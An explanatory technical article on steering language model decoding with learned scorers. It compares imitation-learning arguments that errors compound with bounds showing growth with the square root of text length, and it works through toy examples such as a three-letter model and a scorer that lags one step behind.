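# Compounding error when a learned scorer steers text generation step by step

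## How a scorer steers a language model one token at a time

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step, the model takes the text so far, called the prefix, and computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, and a decoding procedure picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes sampling as picking the most probable token most often and the others occasionally. The procedure then adds the chosen token to the prefix, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in a complete output. The probability of a whole text is the product of its H next-token probabilities.

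Developers often want a model's output to have qualities that its training did not target, such as formality or politeness. They can retrain the model or steer it while it writes. Steering adds a second learned model, the scorer, which rates possible continuations of a prefix. These ratings raise or lower the probabilities from the original model (the base model). *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) presented an early and influential version of this method for text. One of its examples steers a Spanish-to-English translation system toward formal output. The method needs only the base model's output probabilities, so a developer can later swap in a larger base model that divides text into the same tokens. But a learned scorer is always somewhat wrong, and it intervenes at every step. Whether its errors accumulate over a long text is disputed.

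### What ideal steering would sample from

Start with finished texts. The outcome score r(y) of a finished text y is a number that is never negative, for instance 1 for a correct solution to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. If p(y) is the probability that the base model writes y, the target distribution is

p*(y) = p(y) × r(y) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(y) × r(y) over all texts and serves only to make the probabilities add up to one. With a score of 0 or 1, the target is simply the base model's own distribution with the failures struck out. Successful texts keep their relative frequencies, so ideal steering preserves the variety of the base model and does not hunt for a single best answer. Both Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, and Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, set up the problem this way.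 Where the reward is a matter of degree, researchers commonly take r(y) to be the exponential of the reward divided by a constant β. A small β makes for strong steering.

With a 0/1 score, one can sample from the target without scoring prefixes by having the base model write complete texts and discarding failures until one succeeds. But this can take many attempts. Rohatgi and colleagues use a toy model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, where any text containing a c fails. A text of H letters succeeds with probability (2/3)^H, which at 32 letters is about one in 431,000. A procedure that could identify the safe letters at each step would need only 32 steps.

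The true value of a prefix, V(prefix), is the average outcome score of the base model's completions of it. When the outcome score is 0 or 1, the true value is the probability that the text will be a success if the base model finishes it. *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (Chang, Cohen and Sung, 2023) derives this identity by treating decoding as a chain of decisions with a single reward at the end. In the toy model, a prefix of h letters has a true value of (2/3)^(H−h) if it contains no c, and zero otherwise.

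Bayes' rule connects the true value to the target. For a candidate token t,

P(t | prefix, success) = P(t | prefix) × P(success | prefix + t) / P(success | prefix).

The left side is the probability that the target distribution gives to t as the next token. The first factor on the right is the base model's probability for t, and the second is the true value of the prefix with t added. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so one can drop it and rescale the products to sum to one. Stepwise steering chooses each token with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the value of the extended prefix, and never revises earlier tokens.

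The result also holds for outcome scores other than 0 and 1. Each step multiplies the token's base probability by the value after the token divided by the value before it. When these ratios are multiplied over a whole text, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the last value divided by the first. The last value is r(y), because the text is complete, and the first is Z, the value of the empty prefix. The probability of writing y is therefore p(y) × r(y) / Z, which is the target probability. Left-to-right steering with the true value therefore makes no error at any length.

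This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic of a single step. Suppose the prefix is "Do you", a finished sentence scores 1 if it is formal, and only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Base probability | True value | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| prefer | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| need | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
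| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The sum of the products, 0.40, is the true value of "Do you". Tokens with a higher value gain probability, tokens with a lower value lose it, and the probability of "need", whose value is exactly 0.40, doesn't change. The true value of a prefix always equals the average of the true values of its one-token extensions, weighted by their base-model probabilities. A scorer is consistent if its scores have the same property, which many learned scorers lack.

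In practice, people also adjust the strength of the steering. Chang and colleagues raise the value in the rule to a power λ, where 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the rule above. At λ = 2, the probability of "prefer" in the example rises to 0.83. Yang and Klein note that this adjustment is trivial but departs from Bayes' rule, and they leave it out. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues instead multiply the base probability by the exponential of λ times the average future reward. Their rule is optimal for an objective defined one token at a time, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than an objective over whole texts.

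### Fitting a scorer

Computing the true value exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and twenty tokens left to write, there are about 10^94 possible continuations. Sampling a few hundred completions for each candidate token would give a fair estimate, but the system would have to repeat the sampling at every step. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, say that true reward models are never available in practice and that every deployed system relies on an approximation.

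The usual approximation is a regression. The base model writes many complete texts, and a person, a program or another model gives each one an outcome score. Each prefix of a text becomes a training example, labelled with the finished text's score. A network learns to predict the label from the prefix by minimising the squared error. This works because the prediction that minimises squared error is the average label, and the average label of a prefix, over the base model's completions, is its true value. For example, if every label is 0 or 1 and a prefix leads to success 30 times in 100, training moves the prediction for that prefix towards 0.3.

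Yang and Klein trained classifiers on prefixes this way. For a task of completing rhyming couplets, they used passages cut from 10 million samples of GPT-2 Medium, a small language model of the time. Steering raised the share of couplets with the right metre, rhyme and ending from zero to 44%. Mudgal and colleagues proved that, under regularity conditions, training by squared error on the base model's own samples converges to a stationary point of the ideal objective, the squared distance to the true value. They also tried labelling each prefix with the base-model average of the scorer's current values for its extensions, using real scores only for finished texts. This variant can learn from texts the base model didn't write. It pushes the scorer towards consistency but doesn't guarantee it.

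These guarantees assume ideal conditions. Rohatgi and colleagues list the usual sources of error: a network that cannot represent the true value, imperfect optimisation, and too few samples. Shortcuts add a little more error. Yang and Klein score only the 200 tokens that the base model ranks highest, and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also restricts scoring to the top few candidates.

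The scorer is trained to minimise squared error on samples from the base model, so training gives most weight to prefixes that the base model often writes, whereas steering is meant to produce different ones. In the toy model with three letters, a prefix of twenty letters is free of c about once in 3,300 samples. A training set of 10,000 texts would contain about three such prefixes, yet successful steering produces only prefixes of this kind. This mismatch could cause drift, in which errors per step grow because earlier steering has led to prefixes unlike the scorer's training data. How much drift matters depends on how well the scorer generalises, and a network might learn "no c so far" from short prefixes and apply it correctly to long ones. Accumulation, by contrast, means that errors of constant size add up over the horizon, which could happen even if the scorer were equally accurate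 everywhere.

### Kinds of scorer and sizes of step

Scorers come in four main families. An attribute classifier estimates whether a text will have some property, such as formality or freedom from insults. *GeDi* (2020) builds one by applying Bayes' rule to language models that condition on a label for the desired or undesired class. A reward model predicts which responses people prefer, usually after training on pairs of complete responses compared by human judges. A step verifier, also known as a process reward model, rates an unfinished solution, typically in mathematics, and Golowich and colleagues treat its rating as an estimate of the true value. A pair of small language models can also serve as a scorer for a large one if one of the pair has had extra training for the desired behaviour. The ratio of the probabilities the two assign to a continuation indicates how far the training favours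 it. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) uses such ratios, in log form, to compare prefixes.

Not all of these scorers were built to estimate the true value. A reward model trained only on finished responses may give a half-written sentence a score that has little to do with how the sentence is likely to end, in which case the derivation from Bayes' rule provides no guarantee.

The scorer can also steer by blocks of tokens instead of single tokens. In block-level steering, the base model writes several candidate blocks of, for example, 16 tokens, the scorer rates the text so far with each candidate added, and the procedure continues from one of them. Mudgal and colleagues keep the block with the highest score. If the block is as long as the whole response, this becomes best-of-K sampling, in which the base model writes K complete responses and the procedure keeps the highest-scoring one. *Robust Multi-Objective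 Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two on 1,024 prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless replies. With 16-token blocks, four candidates per block gave a higher worst-case reward (the lowest among the several rewards) than best-of-16 over 256-token responses. Longer blocks also shorten the horizon, measured as the number of scored choices. Using 16-token blocks instead of single tokens reduces that number from 256 to 16 for a 256-token response.

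### Measuring how far steered text is from the target

Total variation distance is one of two measures of distance between probability distributions that recur in this literature. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same text. If the distance between the steered output and the target is 0.05, the frequency of any property of the text, such as having a certain length, topic or word, differs between them by at most five percentage points.

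The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over texts x drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are the same and has no upper limit, and swapping P and Q generally changes it. It is convenient for long texts because the divergence between two distributions over whole texts equals the sum of the average divergences at each step, where each average is over prefixes drawn from P. A small KL divergence also guarantees a small total variation distance, but the converse does not always hold.

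Suppose the scorer in the "Do you" example gives "prefer" 0.88 instead of 0.80, a tenth too high. The steered probability of "prefer" then rises from 0.60 to about 0.62. At this step, the total variation distance from the target is about 0.023 and the KL divergence is about 0.001, both too small to matter in a one-token text. Zhu and Lu prove that such single-pass guidance cannot in general come arbitrarily close to the target unless the scorer is perfect, but their proof does not determine how large the gap becomes as the text grows.

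KL divergence also measures how far steering has moved the output from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues focus on values below 10 because steered models show marked signs of overfitting to the reward above that level. For block-level steering, their upper bound on the divergence is the number of blocks multiplied by (log K − (K−1)/K), where K is the number of candidates per block. With four candidates per block, the bound reaches about 10 after sixteen blocks, so the same rule for choosing a block permits larger departures from the base model in longer responses.

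### The question in dispute

A scorer's small errors at each step may move the steered text further from the target as the horizon grows, and researchers differ on the cause. The oldest explanation comes from imitation learning, in which machines learn to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, argued that compounding is to be expected because a learner's actions determine the situations it meets next, and they derived a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, hold that length alone does not cause the problem. For behaviour cloning, which is supervised prediction of the expert's recorded actions, they prove guarantees that do not worsen with the horizon, given a suitable training loss, a fixed range for the total reward and a limit on the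 complexity of the models. Neither paper studies scorers, so both apply to steering only by analogy. Rohatgi and colleagues study steering directly and attribute the problem to decoding that never revises. They show that small errors in a scorer can ruin stepwise steering over long texts, and that a procedure with backtracking, which sometimes deletes tokens and continues from an earlier prefix, can use the same flawed scorer without the errors growing.

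## The argument from imitation learning that small errors compound

A program that learns to drive by behaviour cloning is a classifier fitted to recordings of a human driver. A classifier normally does about as well on new examples as on its training examples, as long as both come from the same distribution. Driving breaks that condition because the program's own actions determine what it sees next. A slight error puts the car nearer the edge of the road than the human driver ever went, and the recordings don't show how to get back.

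### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage. Take a task of H steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and an expert that always does the same thing in the same state. On the states that the expert visits, the learner picks a different action with probability e at each step. Now let the learner act alone. Until its first mistake, it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in one of the expert's states. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is therefore at most te. After that, the error rate on the expert's states gives no information about the learner's behaviour, and the bound assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every later step. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most te, and the sum over all steps is

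e + 2e + … + He = eH(H + 1)/2 ≈ eH²/2.

If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be eH. A Carnegie Mellon lecture on imitation learning compares this with the total when errors compound.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as H²e, which is twice as large. They fix only the average error rate over the H steps, so a learner could make all its mistakes at the first step, with probability He, and incur a loss at every step from then on. They add that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the loss from behaviour cloning grows with the square of the horizon.

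The table below shows the results for an error rate of one in a thousand. The third column assumes that the learner never recovers from its first mistake.

| Horizon | Lost steps if each mistake costs one step | Lost steps without recovery | eH²/2 | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 500 | 63% |

A learner loses about 75 times as many steps on a task ten times as long. This growth eventually slows, since the learner can't lose more steps than the task has.

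Ross and colleagues take an example from Kääriäinen (2006) that is closer to text. A predictor learns to give the next item of a sequence from the previous correct item, with error rate e, and then has to run on its own previous outputs. The expected number of wrong items is H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(H+1))/(4e) + 1/2. At e = 0.001, this comes to 4.7 wrong items in 100 and 284 in 1,000. The formula fits a chain in which one slip makes every following item wrong until a second slip cancels the first, so about half the items in a very long sequence are wrong.

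### Why a single outcome score loses only linearly

H is squared for two reasons. A longer task gives more chances to make a first mistake, and it leaves more steps that can go wrong afterward. The second reason doesn't apply when a finished text gets a single outcome score between 0 and 1. A mistake can then lower the score by at most 1, however early it happens, so the expected loss is at most the chance of ever making a mistake, which is at most eH.

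So the quadratic rate applies to quantities that add up along the text, such as the number of insults in a long story. For whether a proof is correct, the rate is linear, which is still a serious loss, as the last column of the table shows. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out the simplest version, in which every step succeeds independently with probability p and any error is fatal. The chance of finishing a task of H steps is then p^H, and it falls to one half at H = ln(0.5)/ln(p). With 99% accuracy per step that is 69 steps, and with 99.9% it is 693. They use this formula to support optimism, because once accuracy per step is high, a small improvement makes much longer tasks feasible.

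### DAgger and the need for recovery

If cloning fails because the learner has no examples from the states that its own mistakes lead to, the obvious remedy is to supply some. Interactive correction means collecting labels on the states that the learner itself reaches and retraining on them. Ross and colleagues proposed a version called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
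2. The current learner performs the task. In early rounds the expert may take over at random steps, since a poor learner would otherwise spend the round in states that a better one will never see.
3. For every state that came up, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there.
4. These examples join all the earlier ones, and a new learner trains on the whole collection.
5. After N rounds, the learner that does best on validation runs is the result.

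With J for the total expected cost of a task, their guarantee is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uHe_N + a constant,

provided that the number of rounds N is at least about uH, up to logarithmic factors. Here e_N is the average error of the best single learner on the states from all N rounds. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The proof compares a run by the learner with a run in which the expert takes over for the last step, then for the last two, and so on back to the start. Each of these changes affects one action. That action is wrong with probability e on average, and if it is wrong it costs at most u, so H changes cost at most uHe.

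How fast the loss grows with H then depends on u. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, u is a small constant and the loss grows only linearly. With u = 5, an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the term uHe_N is 5, compared with 368 lost steps without recovery. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u is as large as H, and DAgger's guarantee is quadratic again.

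Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, using simple linear controllers. In a kart race on a track floating in space, behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of expert data, because the laps were nearly identical and included no examples of recovering from mistakes. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes old and new controllers at random, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training. After 15 rounds of DAgger, it never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned controller often got stuck against an obstacle, a position missing from its data. Controllers trained on their own runs encountered that position in later rounds and learned to get out of it. These systems are small and old, but they isolate the cause well, because adding data from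 the learner's own states helped when adding more expert data did not.

The method needs an expert that can label any state on request. It also needs some available learner to do well on all the collected states at once, or e_N is large and the guarantee is weak. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the case where no available model can represent the target exactly. They compared the trained model's error over whole sequences with that of the best model in its class. For any training objective that sums per-step losses, the ratio of the two errors grows at least in proportion to H in the worst case. The result also covers the objectives of interactive methods, so better training states can't make up for a model that is too weak for the task.

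### From driving to writing

The argument carries over to steering if the parts correspond in this way:

| Imitation learning | Steering |
|---|---|
| State | Prefix |
| Action | Next token |
| Expert | Target distribution |
| Learner | The steered sampler: base model and scorer together |
| Training states, which come from the expert | The scorer's training prefixes, which come from the base model or from human text |

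In their work on backtracking, Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that learned scorers are subject to the "curse of horizon", a folklore principle in imitation learning and several neighbouring fields that long horizons amplify learning errors. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) applies the same argument, from Ross and Bagnell, to verifiers that accept or reject each step of a solution. It separates two kinds of mistake that the original bound treats alike. Accepting a faulty step can let a wrong answer through, while rejecting a sound step may only cause the system to answer "I don't know".

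The correspondence is weakest in the last row of the table. In behaviour cloning, the learner trains on the expert's states and leaves them only by making a mistake. But a scorer trained on the base model's samples may have to score unfamiliar prefixes even when the steering is perfect.

### Accumulation and drift

The worst case in the quadratic bound combines accumulation and drift. If the error rate stays fixed at e, accumulation alone produces about eH errors in H steps. The bound on total cost holds without evidence of drift because it assumes the maximum cost after the first mistake. Whether real systems come near the bound depends on how strong drift is and how well they recover.

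An example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows errors accumulating without drift. In the toy model with three letters, suppose the scorer is exactly right except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%. Steering then writes *a* with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5 at every step, regardless of the preceding text. There is no drift because the scorer is no worse on strange prefixes than on familiar ones. Yet as the text gets longer, the excess of *a*'s becomes easier to detect and the steered distribution moves away from the target.

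A reference model makes it possible to measure accumulation and drift separately. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) did this for a small student model trained to imitate a larger teacher model on images and text. It summed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token of the response, once using prefixes from the reference responses and once using prefixes the student had written. The first total grows by accumulation alone, and the difference between the totals is the part due to drift. On 1,000 held-out responses of more than 100 tokens, the difference grew with length.

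Data from the states the learner itself reaches helps against drift, because it covers states missing from the original training data. It has no special advantage over other additional data when the error is constant.

### What researchers measured in ordinary language models

An ordinary language model has the same mismatch even without a scorer, a problem called exposure bias. It learns to predict the next token of human text but generates text by continuing its own prefixes. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) pointed out that standard training is behaviour cloning with human text as the expert. They used the imitation results to argue that the total error over a text of H tokens ranges from eH, if errors do not build up, to at most H²e, if they build up as badly as possible. The imitation results apply only loosely here, because the original bound assumes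 a loss of at most 1 per step, while their error measure, a KL divergence, has no upper limit.

Their test used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Because the true distribution of human text is unknown, they used a second GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia articles, as the expert. The model under test received the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages and continued each passage up to a length of 512 tokens. They calculated the excess error, the percentage by which the total error on the model's own prefixes exceeded the total that would be expected over the same number of tokens on human prefixes. They call this error accumulation, but the term used here is drift.

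| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling from the most probable tokens (94% of probability) | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the top 100 tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 0.16 |

The model and its error on human prefixes were the same in every row, so the differences come from the prefixes each decoding method produced. This is relevant to steering, which also changes the decoding but not the base model. (For greedy decoding, a figure caption in the paper gives over 70% instead of 61%.) Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's quality, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error on human prefixes but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own prefixes, so a developer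 who checks a model only on human text would miss most of the compounding error.

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as near-quadratic, but the effect was modest. An excess of 61% means 1.6 times the error expected without any build-up, while the quadratic worst case at more than 400 generated tokens would be more than 400 times that error. The stand-in for the expert is a further weakness because it also learned from human text, so its own probabilities are least reliable on the repetitive passages where the measured errors were largest.

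He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had found less evidence that errors compound. They gave a language model trained on Wikipedia prefixes written either by humans or by the model itself, and compared the quality of what it wrote next. If errors compound, human prefixes should help, and longer ones should help more. Human prefixes of 20 to 60 words improved the scores by less than 1%, and on most measures the improvement did not clearly grow with length. Shuffling the words of the human prefixes worsened the scores by about 6% to 10%, but the model still wrote fairly good text afterwards, which the researchers called self-recovery.

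The two results are compatible. He and colleagues used sampling, which did better than greedy decoding in the later study, and they stopped at 60-word prefixes. Their main measures compare overlapping words and phrases, which can miss a change in the underlying probabilities. Together, the studies support moderate drift rather than the worst case in models of that period, and the amount of drift depends heavily on the decoding method.

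Experiments on newer models show the effect more clearly, because experimenters can put errors into the prefix on purpose. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to words. At each turn, the models received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the history. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made at that turn. Larger models were just as susceptible, but Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers noted that these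 models did not refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned.

The effect also depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) replaced the running sum with a written counter that goes up by one each turn, and accuracy held on that task. Later errors also don't always result from an error in the prefix. In an experiment in *From Architecture to Output* (2026), 92.5% of 106 answers contained errors after a certain fact the model had committed to. Replacing that fact reduced the share to 48.1%, with no detectable difference between true and false replacements.

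Language models also have a counterpart to DAgger. When a small student model learns from a large teacher, the student can write its own text and the teacher can supply its predictions for each of the student's prefixes. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) gives the familiar reason, that a student trained on fixed prefixes never learns to recover from its own mistakes. *DistillLens* (2026) compared methods for training a 120-million-parameter student, scoring its outputs by their overlap with reference answers. Standard training on fixed text scored 17.2, and three methods that use the student's own text scored 17.5, 17.9 and 21.3. The paper's own method, which also matches the models' intermediate layers, scored 21.1 with fixed text alone. Training on the student's own text therefore helps, but matching the teacher more closely on fixed text can help nearly as much.

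### Which steps of the argument hold for steering

The feedback at the heart of the argument holds exactly. Each chosen token becomes part of the prefix, and stepwise steering never removes it.

Counting first mistakes also works if e is redefined. The target distribution chooses tokens at random, so there is no single correct token. Instead of the chance of a mistake, e is now the total variation distance between the steered and target probabilities for the next token, averaged over prefixes from the target. One can always draw two tokens together, one from each distribution, so that they differ with probability equal to the distance between the distributions. Two texts drawn this way differ somewhere with probability at most eH, so the total variation distance between whole texts is at most eH, and so is the loss in an outcome score between 0 and 1. In the earlier "Do you" example, where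 the scorer rated one token a tenth too high, the distance at one step was about 0.023. If every step were like that, the bound would reach 1 after about 44 tokens and would no longer rule out any loss. The bound is only an upper limit, so this does not mean that a text of 44 tokens will go wrong.

Training controls the scorer's error on the base model's prefixes, but e is the error on the target's prefixes, so applying the imitation bound requires assuming that the scorer generalises from one to the other. If outcome scores are at most 1, the target distribution produces a given prefix at most 1/Z times as often as the base model does, where Z is the base model's average outcome score. The average error can therefore be up to 1/Z times larger on the target's prefixes. If the base model succeeds 30% of the time, this factor is 3.3, which does little harm to an accurate scorer. In the toy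 model with 32 letters, it is about 431,000. The guarantee is thus weakest when success is rare, which is also when steering would save the most work compared with discarding failures. For a scorer trained on human text, there is no such limit on how much the error can grow.

A small error in the score can cause a much larger error in the choice of token. Suppose two equally probable tokens have true values of 0.01 and 0.02, and the scorer gives both 0.02. The mean squared error is only 0.00005, which looks excellent in training. But the target distribution gives the second token a probability of 2/3, while steering gives it 1/2. Steering depends on the ratios between scores, so the argument requires a scorer that is accurate in relative terms, including on prefixes that are unlikely to succeed. A scorer that overrates all the candidates by the same factor causes no error at that step, because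 the factor cancels.

The argument's weakest assumption is that a text never recovers from an error. With an outcome score of 0 or 1, a perfect sampler that took over after a bad token would still succeed every time, as long as success remained possible. So in DAgger's terms, u is 0 for most tokens and 1 for the few that rule success out. Which tokens rule it out depends on the task. A wrong line in a mathematical solution may not, since the model can correct it later. But if the score requires a text without insults, a single insult does, because stepwise steering cannot delete it.

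## What slightly wrong scores do to a long text

The imitation argument puts an upper limit on the harm a scorer's errors can do, but it doesn't show that small errors ever do real harm in steering. The three-letter example from Rohatgi and colleagues, in which the scorer overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, is simple enough that we can calculate the harm exactly.

### A 10% error in favour of one letter

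A *c* makes the text fail, so it never appears in steered texts or in texts from the target. The other two letters are equally good, so each has probability 1/2 under the target, but steering gives *a* a probability of 1.1/(1.1 + 1) = 11/21, or about 0.524, at every step. Generating a steered text is therefore like repeatedly tossing a slightly biased coin instead of a fair one.

Steering gives equal probability to any two texts of the same length with the same number of *a*'s, and so does the target. The total variation distance between the two distributions over texts therefore equals the distance between their binomial distributions for the number of *a*'s.

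| Horizon | Average number of *a*'s, target | Average number of *a*'s, steered | Standard deviation, target | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 15.8 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The surplus of *a*'s grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length. At 100 letters the surplus is about half a standard deviation, so it is hard to detect in a single text. At 10,000 letters it is almost five standard deviations. About 99% of steered texts then have more than 5,119 *a*'s, compared with fewer than 1% of texts from the target.

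Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in general, if the scorer overrates *a* by a fraction ε, the distance is at least a constant times ε√H until it approaches 1. To keep the distance near 0.05, the scorer's error could be about 2.5% at 100 letters but only about 0.25% at 10,000. In all of these cases, the error accumulates without drift.

How much this matters depends on what the text is for. Every steered text in the example is free of *c* and gets the full outcome score, so a developer who checked only the success rate would find nothing wrong. But the steered texts are less varied than the target's. At 10,000 letters, at least half of the target's texts have no more *a*'s than *b*'s, and steering is at least 85,000 times less likely than the target to write each of these, so drawing a few more samples would not recover them.

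### How fast the distance can grow

The same paper gives an upper bound for stepwise steering. Let κ be a number such that every score lies between 1/κ and κ times the true value. In the three-letter example, κ is 1.1. The total variation distance from the target is then at most

H√(2 ln κ).

The proof first bounds the error at a single step. A token's score is wrong by a factor of at most κ, and so is the sum that rescales the probabilities, so the steered probability of a token is at most κ² times its target probability. The KL divergence of the steered choice from the target choice is therefore at most 2 ln κ. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between them is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, though the paper uses a looser form without the half. Adding these distances over H steps gives the paper's bound. With κ = 1.1, the bound exceeds 1 from the third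 token on, so it no longer guarantees anything, because total variation distance can't exceed 1.

Much of this weakness comes from converting the KL divergence to a bound separately at every step. KL divergences add up exactly over the steps, so they can be added first and converted once. For 100 steps with a KL divergence of 0.0001 each, converting each step and then adding gives a bound of 0.71. Adding first gives a total divergence of 0.01, which converts to a bound of 0.07. In general, adding first puts the sum under a single square root, so for H steps with equal divergences the bound grows with √H.

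The limit on each step can also be much tighter. When scores are within a factor κ of the truth, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, limits the KL divergence to (ln κ)²/2 per step. For κ = 1.1, that is 0.0045 instead of 0.19.

| Method | Bound on the distance | Length at which the bound reaches 1, for κ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Convert each step, then add | H√(2 ln κ) | 3 tokens |
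| Add the KL divergences, then convert once | √(H ln κ) | 11 tokens |
| The same, with the tighter limit per step | ½ ln κ √H | about 440 tokens |

The three-letter example also grows with √H, so no bound of this kind could have a slower rate. The expected loss in an outcome score between 0 and 1 can also grow no faster than √H. For a quantity that adds up along the text, such as the number of insults, applying the bound to the prefix at each step and adding the results shows that the total grows no faster than H^1.5. Errors that stay within the same factor everywhere therefore cannot cause the H² growth of the imitation bound. That growth requires drift, meaning that the scorer's relative error gets worse on the prefixes that steering reaches. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the scorer is consistent, the bound does not grow with H.

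Zhu and Lu instead measure the scorer's error by comparing the score of each prefix with the base-model average of the scores of its one-token extensions. Their ε is the largest relative gap between the two, so a consistent scorer has ε = 0. They prove that the total variation distance after t steps is at most 2tε, and infer that this kind of guidance brings no meaningful improvement once ε exceeds 1/(2H). That doesn't follow, because the true distance can be far below an upper bound. In the three-letter example ε is 0.05, so the bound reaches 1 after ten letters, when the true distance is about 0.06.

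The lower bound is stronger evidence of a real limit because it covers every method that can only sample tokens from the base model and look up scores. In the worst case, the running time of any such method must grow at least in proportion to (1 + ε)^(2H/3) to get within a distance of 1/3 of the target. With ε = 0.05, that quantity is about 26 at 100 steps and about 10^14 at 1,000. It grows this fast because small inconsistencies between scores can multiply. If each score differs by only 5% from the average of its successors' scores, a score a hundred steps before the end can still be wrong by a factor of 1.05^100, or about 130.

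Golowich and colleagues studied methods that write several texts in parallel, copying the partial texts with high scores and dropping the others. With a perfect scorer, one text is enough. They prove that with a scorer that is wrong by up to a constant factor (about 20 in their proof), the number of texts must grow with the horizon unless the method can look ahead to later scores. However, the minimum they prove grows very slowly and is still below two texts at a horizon of a million.

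The same researchers made a step verifier's scores sharper or flatter on ten mathematics problems and measured how far the scores departed from the true values. Larger departures often went with more correct answers. The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some correct ones. A user who needs one correct solution may accept that loss, but it is a failure for someone who wants the base model's full range of correct solutions.

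### A scorer that is one step late

In the three-letter example, the scorer still gives useful guidance because it rules out every *c*. A second example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows that a scorer can be within a factor of two of the true value on every prefix yet still give no guidance.

The base model writes H binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome score is e^n for a text with n ones, so each additional 1 multiplies the score by e, about 2.72. The target distribution therefore writes a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73, at every step. For a prefix of h digits with n ones so far, the true value is

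e^n × ((1 + e)/2)^(H−h).

The second factor is the average contribution of the digits still to come, about 1.86 each.

Suppose the scorer is right but one step late, giving each prefix the true value of that prefix without its last digit. Adding a 0 and adding a 1 then get the same score, because the two extensions differ only in the digit that the scorer leaves out. Multiplying the base probabilities by equal scores changes nothing, so the steered text is the base model's text, with 50% ones instead of 73%. At 100 digits, the total variation distance from the target is already about 0.98.

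Yet the individual scores look tolerable. The score is 1.86 times too high if the last digit is 0 and 1.46 times too low if it is 1. Multiplied together, these errors make a factor of e, which exactly cancels the preference for 1 that steering should have had.

Such delays could easily arise in practice. A classifier for insults, for instance, may recognise an offensive word only after all its tokens have been generated, which is too late for stepwise steering to prevent it. Rohatgi and colleagues also built a task in which training should produce a delay. At many positions, the true value depends on whether a certain count of earlier digits is odd or even, a pattern known to be hard for neural networks to learn, while other positions reveal the answer. A trained scorer can then be accurate at the easy positions and nearly uninformative at the hard ones before them.

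The delayed scores still contain information, because the score at the next step shows whether the last digit was a good choice. Stepwise steering cannot use that information, because the digit is already fixed by then.

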